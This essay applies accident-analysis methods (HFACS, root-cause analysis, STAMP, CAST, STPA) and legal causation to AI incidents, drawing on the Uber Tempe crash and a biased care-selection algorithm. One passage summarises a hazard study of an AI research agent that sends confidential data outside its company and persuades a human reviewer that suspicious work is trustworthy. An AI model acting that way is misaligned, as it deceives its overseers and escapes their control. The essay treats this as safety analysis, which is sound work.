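The psychologist James Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each barrier between a hazard and a person has holes that open and close at random, and harm occurs when the holes line up. The shop's three slices were the agent's check, the manager's approval and the bank limit. But the manager's lapses were not random, because the manager relied on the agent's summary and so was most likely to miss an error when the agent had made one. The model helps explain why accidents need several failures, but it can make the shop's defences look more independent than they were.

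Reason also distinguished active failures, which are the last unsafe acts before an accident, from latent failures, which can lie unnoticed for weeks or longer. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, admired this theory but complained that it never defined the holes. They used more than 300 US naval aviation accidents to develop a classification, known as HFACS, and later refined it with other military and civilian data. It has four levels:

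- *Unsafe acts* are errors (of skill, decision or perception) and violations of the rules.
- *Preconditions* include tiredness and poor communication in the crew.
- *Unsafe supervision* includes pairing two inexperienced pilots for a night flight into known bad weather.
- *Organisational influences* include budget cuts that reduce training.

Estimates cited by Shappell and Wiegmann attribute 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents at least partly to human error. Their Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) makes investigators look for what contributed to the error. If two inexperienced pilots crash, the report has to cover the supervisor who paired them as well as their actions in the cockpit. *An integrated analysis method for critical human factors and paths* reports that coal mining, shipping, construction and other industries have since adopted HFACS, but warns that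 it classifies causes without measuring them.

An AI agent is harder to place. NASA's *Human Factors Handbook* (2023), which sets out the agency's own 19-category version of HFACS, lists automation under preconditions, as part of the "technological environment" that affects what people do. That suits an autopilot with a confusing display, but it fits the shop's agent less well because the agent itself judged the invoice to be genuine. Ezell and colleagues' framework for agent incidents draws on HFACS but puts the agent in the pilot's place, which seems right as long as the investigator also looks for what led to the agent's error.

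### Finding causes in AI incident reports

*Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024), a four-week course project by a chartered engineer, proposed using language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes the project as a demonstration of fault-tree analysis. The approach is appealing because a model could process far more reports than a team of engineers.

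The reports limit what a reader can infer. Ezell and colleagues point out that public data leave out an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A news story about the shop would probably mention the false invoice but not whether the agent had opened the list of orders. A language model could fill that gap with a plausible cause, and the resulting fault tree would look as tidy as one based on the agent's logs.

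Mylius later developed the AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify reports from a public database. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers and eight models classified the same ten incidents. All eight models comfortably beat the human baseline on causes. This is encouraging, but the models probably had an easier target. The baseline was how often the reviewers agreed with each other before discussing the incidents, while the models were scored against the answers the reviewers settled on afterwards.

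The causal categories were also very broad. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the categories cover which entity caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. A model could correctly classify the false invoice as caused by an AI, by accident, after deployment, without helping the shop decide whether to fix the order check or the bank access.

Official reporting forms only partly settle what counts as a cause. A European Commission template includes the question "What is the likely cause?" and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. The OECD's framework distinguishes between AI as a direct cause and as a contributing factor, and offers categories such as overreliance and human error. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports. In answering the Commission's question, the engineers and the accountant could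 honestly give a regulator different causes for the same loss.

### Is there a single root cause?

Critics of five whys object that it follows a single chain and assumes that the deepest link is the best place to act. A popular but inaccurate teaching story illustrates the problem. In the story, cleaning was damaging the Washington Monument. The monument needed cleaning because of pigeons, which came for spiders, which came for midges, which came for the lights, so the solution was to turn on the lights an hour later. The real case involved the Lincoln Memorial, where pigeons were not a problem. Turning the lights on later did reduce the midges by about 85 per cent, but tourists who had come to take photographs complained every day until the lights went back on.

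Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) brought such criticism to web engineering, crediting the safety writers Todd Conklin, Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson. Leveson's alternative, STAMP, explains accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints across a whole system. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes even the multi-layered Swiss cheese model with the older chain-of-event models, and argues that an accident model's assumptions shape what the analysis finds.

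Critics also object that investigators stop at human error. The National Patient Safety Foundation rejects it as a root cause, because if a well-trained nurse makes a mistake in ordinary conditions, another nurse can make it too. Retraining the first nurse doesn't make the others any less likely to make it. Stopping at "the model hallucinated" has a similar problem, but a developer who corrects a weakness in a model can correct it for every customer at once. Retraining is therefore more effective for models than for nurses, though the business using the model still needs a defence against the errors that remain.

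Investigators may also stop at whatever they can easily fix. TapRooT's *Root Cause Analysis*, from a company that sells training in the subject, gives a 1980s definition that limits root causes to those "that management has control to fix". This is practical for a factory that controls its own machines, but with an AI agent it lets each organisation stop investigating at the limit of what it controls. The shop would not examine the model's training, and the model developer would not examine the shop's bank settings.

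Practitioners reply that much of this criticism describes bad practice. NHS Education for Scotland teaches that the "five whys" technique is not meant to identify a single person, event or root cause. The National Patient Safety Foundation dislikes the term "root cause analysis" partly because it implies there is only one cause, and urges reviewers not to stop at the first contributing factor they find. Shappell and Wiegmann consider even choosing a "primary" cause "fraught with problems".

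The Foundation also grades remedies, mainly by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. Tubing that physically cannot connect to the wrong device is a stronger action, while training, warnings and new policies are weaker ones. Two nurses who calculate a dose independently are an intermediate safeguard, but a second nurse who merely reviews the first's calculation is a weaker one. Each review should recommend at least one stronger or intermediate action. In the shop, a manager who consults the order book is likewise a better safeguard than one who reads the agent's summary. The strongest remedy there would be a list of approved payees that the agent cannot change.

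This answers the objection about a single cause well, because a team can recommend and rank several remedies without deciding which cause was the "real" one. It only partly answers the objection about control. The Foundation tells teams to recommend the most effective actions they can think of and let managers decide whether the cost is worthwhile, which should stop teams from considering only easy fixes. But a hospital's managers can approve changes only within the hospital, and the shop's owner cannot order the software company to tighten its agent's default settings.

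## How do STAMP and CAST explain an accident?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explains accidents by studying who controls what, even when the controls belong to separate organisations, such as the furniture shop, the software company and the bank. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2003), she argued that the most effective accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones. She calls her model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

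Under STAMP, safety depends on enforcing safety constraints, which are limits on how a system may behave. A chemical plant might have to keep the pressure in a reactor below a certain value, and the shop might have to pay only for goods it ordered. An accident happens when people, machines and organisations interact in a way that breaks a constraint and no control prevents it. This can happen even if no part fails.

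### An explosion with no broken parts

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) gives the example of a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop to replace its catalyst pellets. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the pellets and produced gas. Everyone had believed that this reaction could not happen. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose above its maximum level, so an automatic system closed the path to the flare, which burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as the designers intended, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working opposite.

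Leveson points out that no physical control failed until the vessels burst. An analyst using NASA's root-cause method could still include the closed gas path in a causal tree, because the but-for test does not require anything to have broken. But a team that starts by looking for failed parts may never ask whether two working devices could be dangerous together.

Leveson thinks software makes such accidents more common because it does not wear out like a valve. It usually contributes to a loss by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. This describes only part of what went wrong when the shop paid a false invoice. The bank's limit worked as intended when it let the $4,800 payment through, but nobody intended the agent to report a purchase order that did not exist.

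### Control structures and process models

A control structure is a map of who or what controls what. Each controller (a person, an organisation or a program) issues commands, called control actions, and receives information, called feedback. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the current state of what it controls. Engineers usually call this a mental model when the controller is a person.

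The shop's manager controls the agent by giving it tasks and approving payments, and gets feedback from its one-line summaries. In the manager's process model, the agent had found a genuine order, so it was reasonable to approve the false invoice. The feedback was weak because the manager's only information about the agent's check came from the agent.

A control structure shows this weakness as a missing arrow from the order book to the manager. The analyst could easily overlook it on the shop's fault tree by using an old figure for the manager's error rate. However, the fault tree gives the shop a number for comparing a lower bank limit with a better model. Leveson's approach does not, because she defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures.

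Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. In the shop's case, they might look like this:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires. The bank does not hold the payment.
- The controller gives an unsafe command. The manager approves the false invoice.
- The controller gives a command too early or too late. The manager cancels the payment after the money has gone.
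- The controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long. The shop leaves the agent's access to its account switched on after the agent has paid the month's bills.

The fourth applies only to continuous actions, as *Unsafe Communication* notes, so it would not apply to a single click on "approve".

### The five steps of CAST

Investigators apply the theory of STAMP to a past accident through a procedure called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Leveson's 2019 handbook sets out the five steps of CAST, which her analysis of the Moerdijk explosion illustrates.

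Investigators first assemble the facts. They decide what belongs to the system, identify the loss, and name the hazard, a system state that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. At Moerdijk, the hazard was a runaway reaction. Investigators also write down the constraint that should have prevented the hazard. They list the events to raise questions, rather than to choose one as the cause.

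They then model the control structure. Leveson's model for Moerdijk extends from the physical equipment, through the automatic control system and the operators, to Shell's management and the Dutch regulators.

The third step is to ask why each controller's actions made sense at the time. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, investigators record each controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model and the context for its behaviour. The Moerdijk operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and nobody had given them information on how fast the temperature was rising. They had no training in starting up the plant, and they considered alarms normal during a restart.

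Investigators ask the same question about people further from the reactor. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Dutch regulators, who had limited resources, mainly checked that companies had the right written procedures and made only a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.

Next, investigators look for flaws across the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes that no single controller was watching. Moerdijk's designers and operators shared the false belief about ethylbenzene, so neither group could correct the other. The new catalyst had already led to similar incidents, without explosions, at other Shell sites. Leveson asks whether Shell had recorded this information and whether Moerdijk's designers looked for it.

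The last step is to recommend changes. Leveson suggests that Shell could have monitored the catalyst for changes in its composition, which would have warned the company that an old safety assumption might no longer hold. She could only guess at some of management's reasons, because the official accident report did not explain them. Anyone who uses news reports to apply CAST to an AI incident will have the same problem, and it will probably be worse.

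### What CAST does with blame

The MIT slides advise investigators to get away from blame, or "who", and concentrate on "why". People are more likely to explain a mistake honestly if they do not expect punishment, and an investigator who has found someone to blame is tempted to stop there. Leveson complains that most accident reports would call the Moerdijk operators' actions human "failures" and look no further.

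CAST analysts instead describe a controller's "role in the loss" or "contribution to the incident". This wording changes the tone more than the content, because a CAST record still states what each controller was responsible for and how its actions contributed to the harm. A lawyer could easily read that as a duty and a breach. The reasons an action made sense could also help an operator in court but hurt the case of an employer who provided no training.

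### CAST and STPA on AI systems

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025), data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, first analysed 100 incidents from a public database. In each, an AI system had caused tangible harm or nearly done so. They found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, often because a moving machine did not keep a safe distance. People also lost freedom or income, often because a decision system imposed a penalty or withheld a benefit.

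None of these losses or hazards was specific to AI, which somewhat supports using an established safety method. However, Walsh and Schulker add that the unsafe actions behind the hazards, and the solutions, may be specific to AI.

They then applied CAST to one incident. A health system used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The developers had trained it on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so their claims make them look healthier than they are.

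| Controller | Role in the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted a poor stand-in for need | They could not see how the model worked and had no feedback on its results in use. |
| Engineers | Chose insurance costs as the stand-in | They knew too little about the medical and social context, had no better measure and received no feedback. |
| Algorithm | Left out patients with complex needs | It predicted future claims instead of future needs. |
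| Doctors | Left out patients with complex needs | The model made some decisions automatically, and the doctors trusted it and had a similar bias. |

Walsh and Schulker recommended involving medical experts and diverse panels in the design, predicting a different measure of health, publishing anonymised results, and considering other ways to combine the model with doctors' judgement. They warned that giving doctors the final decision would help only if the doctors did not have the same bias. This warning is useful because human approval is a common remedy for AI errors. An engineer who stopped at "the model predicted the wrong thing" would have missed both this problem and the lack of feedback to everyone who could have corrected the model.

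The analysis is less convincing about the engineers. It attributes their choice partly to the lack of a better measure, but then recommends one, the number of active chronic conditions. If the engineers could have used that measure, investigators still need to ask why they didn't.

The care model only scored patients, so it was not an AI agent. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) studied an imaginary agent that does research inside an AI company and can access confidential code. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the forward-looking counterpart to CAST. Analysts identify the losses they want to avoid, model the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause those actions.

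Mylius started from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The threat model listed 18 hazards. Mylius focused on one, the agent sending confidential data outside the company, and examined four unsafe control actions in detail. In one, the company's safety team spots the problem but shuts the agent down too late, because the company wants to finish important research and the team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer that suspicious work is trustworthy.

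Testing the model alone would probably not reveal either weakness. But Mylius does not claim that only STPA could reveal them, and acknowledges that the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. The study therefore shows that analysts can apply STPA to an agent, but not that STPA works better than another systematic method.

### Two analyses of a Google Maps incident

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026), by a reliability engineer at Google, offers a more direct comparison. Google Maps began showing "(balance)" after the names of some American cities. The word came from a US Census dataset, which listed Indianapolis as "Indianapolis city (balance)". Google's specialists had checked the data for four states and found nothing wrong, but six other states contained misnamed cities.

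A root-cause analysis identified two causes. The evaluation tool could not detect incorrect city names, and the import policy did not specify which states to sample. The analysis led to seven fixes, including flagging special characters, checking prominent cities and having a team review the most important datasets.

Checking prominent cities seems an especially good fix, because better sampling of states might not have been enough. If the specialists had picked four of the 50 states at random, they would have missed all six affected states about 59 per cent of the time.

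Barroso then used CAST to ask why the people involved had acted as they did. The team responsible for the import policy believed it would catch any problem, because earlier datasets had been uniform across the country and Google had never imported city information from the Census before. The engineers were slow to remove the bad data because they did not know how large the problem was, they thought removal was unnecessary, and it was unclear whether they or the import team were responsible. More generally, Barroso found that Google's checks had not kept up with the growth of its datasets.

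The clearest gain from CAST is that it covers the slow removal of bad names. All seven fixes from the root-cause analysis aimed to catch those names before publication, and none would have helped Google remove them sooner.

Barroso also criticises how analysts choose events for a causal chain. Besides stopping at human error or an easy fix, they may stop at a familiar or politically convenient event. The criterion for stopping, stated or not, is called a stop rule. Barroso adds that even if the specialists had found the bad names, Google's leaders could have overridden them and published the data. This is a fair warning against treating a sequence of events as proof of causation, but Barroso gives no sign that the leaders would have overridden the specialists.

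The talk criticizes root-cause analysis too harshly when it labels the method "technical only" and says that it treats symptoms. One of the two root causes was a policy gap, and one of the fixes was a new review team. It is also hard to tell how much of the extra insight came from CAST, since a second look at any incident may reveal more than the first. The slides list the seven fixes from root-cause analysis but give no matching list from CAST, so engineers cannot compare the two sets.

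### Would another analyst find the same causes?

Hollnagel and Macleod (2019) argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that determining a cause is a psychological and social process, which can never be completely free of bias. CAST makes investigators cover the same headings for each controller, but they must still decide which controllers to include and what each one believed.

Walsh and Schulker thought the care programme's engineers had limited awareness of the social context. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not realise that their choice of stand-in was hiding it. Both accounts could be partly right, but the first implies that engineers need help from medical experts, while the second implies that they need a way to test whether their stand-in is misleading them.

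Critics also object that STPA is subjective because it produces no probabilities. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available method when an AI risk is severe and has little history. This is a good reason not to demand precise numbers, but it doesn't show that two experts would reach the same judgement.

*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* (2019) names four widely used systems methods for analysing accidents, including STAMP with CAST, the HFACS classification, and AcciMap, which arranges causes in levels from government policy down to physical events. Agreement between analysts is easier to measure with HFACS, because two analysts can classify the same accident and count how often they choose the same category. Two CAST diagrams are harder to compare, since the analysts may give the same controller different names,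 or one may draw a single "management" box where the other draws three.

HFACS achieves this consistency by limiting what an analyst can record. An analyst could tick the box for unsafe supervision without explaining what the supervisor knew or which feedback was missing. Still, CAST and HFACS have more in common than Leveson's contrast with older approaches suggests. Like CAST, HFACS and Reason's theory of latent failures lead investigators from the last mistake to the organisation behind it. HFACS may be better for finding patterns across hundreds of similar agent incidents, and CAST for understanding the few most serious ones.

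### Where does the system end?

CAST investigators have to draw a boundary around the system at the start, and this choice can limit the investigation as a stop rule does. Investigators who include only the shop will overlook the software company's default settings, just as they would if they stopped at causes the shop could fix.

Leveson included the Dutch regulators in her analysis of Moerdijk. Mylius drew the boundary around the AI company and excluded the internet, which is reasonable for studying the company's own safeguards. Mylius also suggests that an analysis covering regulators and providers of computing power could help them prepare for serious incidents. A sensible rule would be to include anyone who could have enforced the broken constraint, even if they had no legal duty to. The rule can't settle every case, because almost anyone could have enforced the constraint with enough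 money and authority.

A wide boundary also makes the investigation harder, because investigators can draw a box for the model developer but cannot make its staff explain their decisions. They may end up with a detailed account of the shop manager's decisions and a guess about the developer's, which would make the manager's contribution look larger than it was.

### Cost and comparative tests

Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about them earlier. That is a good result for the effort, but the estimate depends on a judgement about what would have happened, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the pilot's report, also co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson.

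A shop that has lost $4,800 would be foolish to pay for months of analysis. The analysis might be worthwhile for the software company if thousands of customers use the same agent, and the company could reuse much of the control structure when investigating later incidents.

Leveson says very few scientific studies compare STPA with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a common method in the chemical industry. A HAZOP team works through a plant's design and considers deviations such as "no flow". Leveson considers a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues the most useful. It examined a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the system before the plant opened and produced 436 actions, but missed the need to cut off a gas supply during a particular kind of shutdown. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

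An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. The team had less than half as many people and less than half the time, and knew the plant less well. It still identified the causes of the fire and the changes that would have prevented it.

This is the strongest evidence for Leveson's approach, but it comes from one plant and one fire. The HAZOP team may have found hazards that the STPA team missed. The STPA team could also ask questions during its analysis. The answers used only material from before the plant opened, but someone who knew about the fire might have given hints unintentionally. The result applies only indirectly to CAST, whose users already know what went wrong. Leveson calls for more comparisons, including of costs and of how well analysts can use the method after training.

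### Does an AI model have a process model?

In ordinary software, the process model may be a set of variables that the program uses to choose its actions. An engineer can compare the temperature that a heating controller has stored with the real one. A language model has no labelled variable for "this invoice matches an order", so an investigator cannot check the shop's agent in the same way.

Walsh and Schulker avoided this difficulty by describing what the engineers had trained the medical algorithm to predict. That is enough for a model with one task, but the shop's agent handles invoices, customer records and email. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large AI model as a single component may only appear to reduce the interactions an analyst has to consider. The model still contains a vast number of components, inputs and human choices.

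Mylius applies STPA to the system around the model and leaves the model's inner workings to a separate field of research. This approach is useful to the shop, because a list of approved payees would block the false invoice even if the agent reported that it matched an order. The model developer also needs to find out why the agent reported a match without opening the list of orders or, if the log shows that it did open the list, why it misread it.

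## Why do courts and safety investigators name different causes?

Every cause has causes of its own, so anyone investigating an accident has to stop somewhere. In 1990 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error, argued that the rule for where to stop depends on the investigator's aim, which may be to explain the event, allocate blame or improve the system. His *Event analysis and the problem of causality* describes this stop rule as pragmatic. Two careful investigators can therefore stop at different causes without either making a mistake.

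The furniture shop lost $4,800 because its agent reported that a false invoice matched an order and because the manager approved the payment. Someone who only wants an explanation will stop tracing causes at something unusual but familiar, such as a manager approving a payment without checking it. Someone who wants to allocate blame will look for a person who made a mistake while in control of their own actions, and will probably stop at the manager too. Someone who wants to improve the system will look for a condition they know how to correct, such as the agent's freedom to pay new suppliers.

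Rasmussen was uneasy about the search for blame because it focuses on the people at the scene, who acted last and often had the least time to think. The managers who planned the work usually had more control over how it would go, but their decisions look like ordinary business, so investigators tend to leave them out.

### Abnormal events and deliberate acts

Hart and Honoré's account of ordinary causal judgement has two similar stopping points: abnormal conditions and free, deliberate acts. Suppose a roof collapses because a neighbour secretly sawed through a beam. The damaged beam is abnormal and explains the collapse, but most people will trace the cause back to the neighbour and stop there, without asking what made the neighbour spiteful.

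What counts as abnormal depends on who is judging. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant in India says a drought caused a famine, while an international food authority says the government's failure to build up reserves caused it. The authority expects droughts, so it treats this one as a background condition. Similarly, a company that always tests its products in a certain way will see nothing abnormal in that practice after an accident, although an outsider might.

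Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* finds good support in experimental psychology for the view that both abnormality and choice influence which causes people select. This doesn't make their selections a good guide to preventing accidents.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, lawyers use the idea of a cause both to explain an event and to attribute responsibility for it, often in combination. A newspaper reader may therefore mistake a finding of liability for the full explanation of an accident, when the court only had to decide whether one party's contribution was enough to make that party pay.

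### The approaches side by side

| | Tort law | Root-cause analysis | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Who should pay for this harm? | What should we correct so that it does not recur? | Why did the controls fail to prevent it? |
| Stop rule | The harm must result from a risk that made the conduct wrongful. | Stop at organisational factors, at problems the team cannot correct, or where the data end. | Stop at the boundary the analysts drew around the system. |
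| Standard of proof | More likely than not | No fixed standard; the team applies a but-for check. | No fixed standard; the analysts use their judgement. |
| Human error | It is a breach if a reasonable person would have acted differently. | It should lead to another "why?", though weak analyses stop there. | Analysts ask why the action made sense at the time. |
| Regulators and other non-parties | They are usually absent unless somebody sues them. | The team often leaves them out because it cannot change them. | Analysts include them if they could have enforced the safety constraint. |
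| Output | A judgment, usually for money | Root causes and corrective actions | Recommendations for controllers throughout the system |

The table leaves out criminal law. Criminal courts decide whether to punish someone, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had built the driving system and fitted it to a Volvo, so Uber was both developer and deployer. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Her job resembled that of an office worker who supervises an AI agent and has to catch its mistakes.

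The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her. |
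| 1.2 | The system recognised that a collision was imminent but held off braking for a second. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away. |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The system had changed its classification of her several times, among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discarded her earlier positions, so the system could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

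Uber's engineers added the one-second delay to avoid sudden stops for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. They also limited the system's braking to 0.71 g and designed it not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the crash. Braking at that limit takes almost 16 mph off a car's speed every second, so braking late would still have made the impact much slower.

Uber had also removed other protections. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and the NTSB found that she was streaming a television show throughout. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber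 Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, most of them minor, and that Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

### What the safety board chose

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by the Arizona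 Department of Transportation.

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of an organisation's actions and decisions. Yet he and the other two members voted for a probable cause that named only the last link.

The board's recommendations followed a different stop rule. Of the six, two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. None concerned Vasquez personally. When it chose a probable cause, the board stopped at a person who had broken a clear rule, much as Hart and Honoré would expect, but it directed its recommendations to organisations that could make the next test safer. Rasmussen's point about aims therefore applies within a single report, and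 the recommendations are more useful than the probable cause to readers who want to prevent another crash.

Some plausible causes appear on neither list of factors. Both lists omit the federal regulator, although the NTSB found the regulator's process for assessing self-driving systems inadequate. They also omit a brick pattern on the central reservation that looked like a footpath leading to the road. Investigators may have left it out because signs there told pedestrians to use the crosswalk and they could not establish how Herzberg had reached the spot. The city replaced the bricks with rocks anyway, because they might mislead other pedestrians even if they had not influenced Herzberg.

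### What the prosecutors and the family did

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. According to Jones Day (2019), the county sent the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a possible conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

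Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Newsday (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said Uber should share the blame because putting her in the car alone had made an eventual crash inevitable. Her lawyers also disputed the account of her phone use, saying she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested that claim.

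Polk's decision is weak evidence that criminal law stops at the individual. She may have thought that Uber did not contribute enough to the death, that its conduct was not criminal, or that she could not prove a crime.

The civil dispute produced even less information about causes. Uber settled with Herzberg's family 11 days after the crash, and the family's lawyer would not reveal the terms. *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) points out that the settlement also spared Uber a court ruling that could have set a precedent on liability for autonomous vehicles.

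A civil trial would probably have placed more liability on Uber than on Vasquez. As her employer, Uber would normally have had to pay for her carelessness as well as its own. It could not easily have argued that her inattention was a superseding cause, because the danger of an inattentive operator was a main reason for calling its testing careless. Jurors might have reduced the award because of Herzberg's own conduct. They might also have assigned some fault to the state, since Arizona law lets jurors assign fault to parties that nobody has sued. Uber would still have paid almost all of the family's compensation, although the safety board had named Vasquez first.

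### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, protecting the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift. Recovery required lowering the nose, but the angle had become so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. American news reports concentrated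 on the pilots' confusion and gave far less prominence to the fact that Airbus knew about icing in these sensors and had started to replace them.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry and the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. In Tempe, by contrast, video of Vasquez looking down appeared within days, and the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault.

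Vasquez only partly fits the idea. She knew about the rule against phones, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, which is a real opportunity to prevent a death. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably respond instantly, but on the NTSB's figures she did not need to.

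The better argument for Vasquez is that her job in the hours before those seconds was one that people do badly. According to the NTSB, research consistently shows that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same trip 73 times. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, saw the same complacency in Uber's managers, who removed the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well. It is fair to blame Vasquez for using her phone, but treating that as the main thing to correct would leave the next operator alone with the same tedious job.

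Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and does not examine legal liability, though she argues that such perceptions can enter official accident reports. The order in which the NTSB listed the causes fits this argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that three board members found the phone use unusually shocking.

### When people blame the machine

Blame can also fall on the AI system. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue in an opinion piece in PNAS, an American scientific journal, that an AI system cannot be morally responsible but that investigators can still learn from people's anger at it. They sort public reactions into three kinds:

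- *Ignorance*: people do not understand how the system reached its result. This points to a lack of transparency or explanation.
- *Diminished control*: people feel that the system overruled them or that they could not intervene. This points to an organisation that gave the system too much authority.
- *Condemnation*: people think that the system did something unacceptable. This points to a breach of shared ethical or safety standards.

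Their main example is a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer. The families of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved, knowing that the algorithm had a 90 per cent error rate and counting on fewer than 1 per cent of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision.

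Killoran and Park warn that an institution can avoid responsibility by saying that the algorithm decided. UnitedHealth's defence instead places responsibility on its reviewers, which is closer to Elish's concern. Whichever account a company gives, an investigator should ask who decided how much the reviewers could see and whether they could realistically overrule the algorithm.

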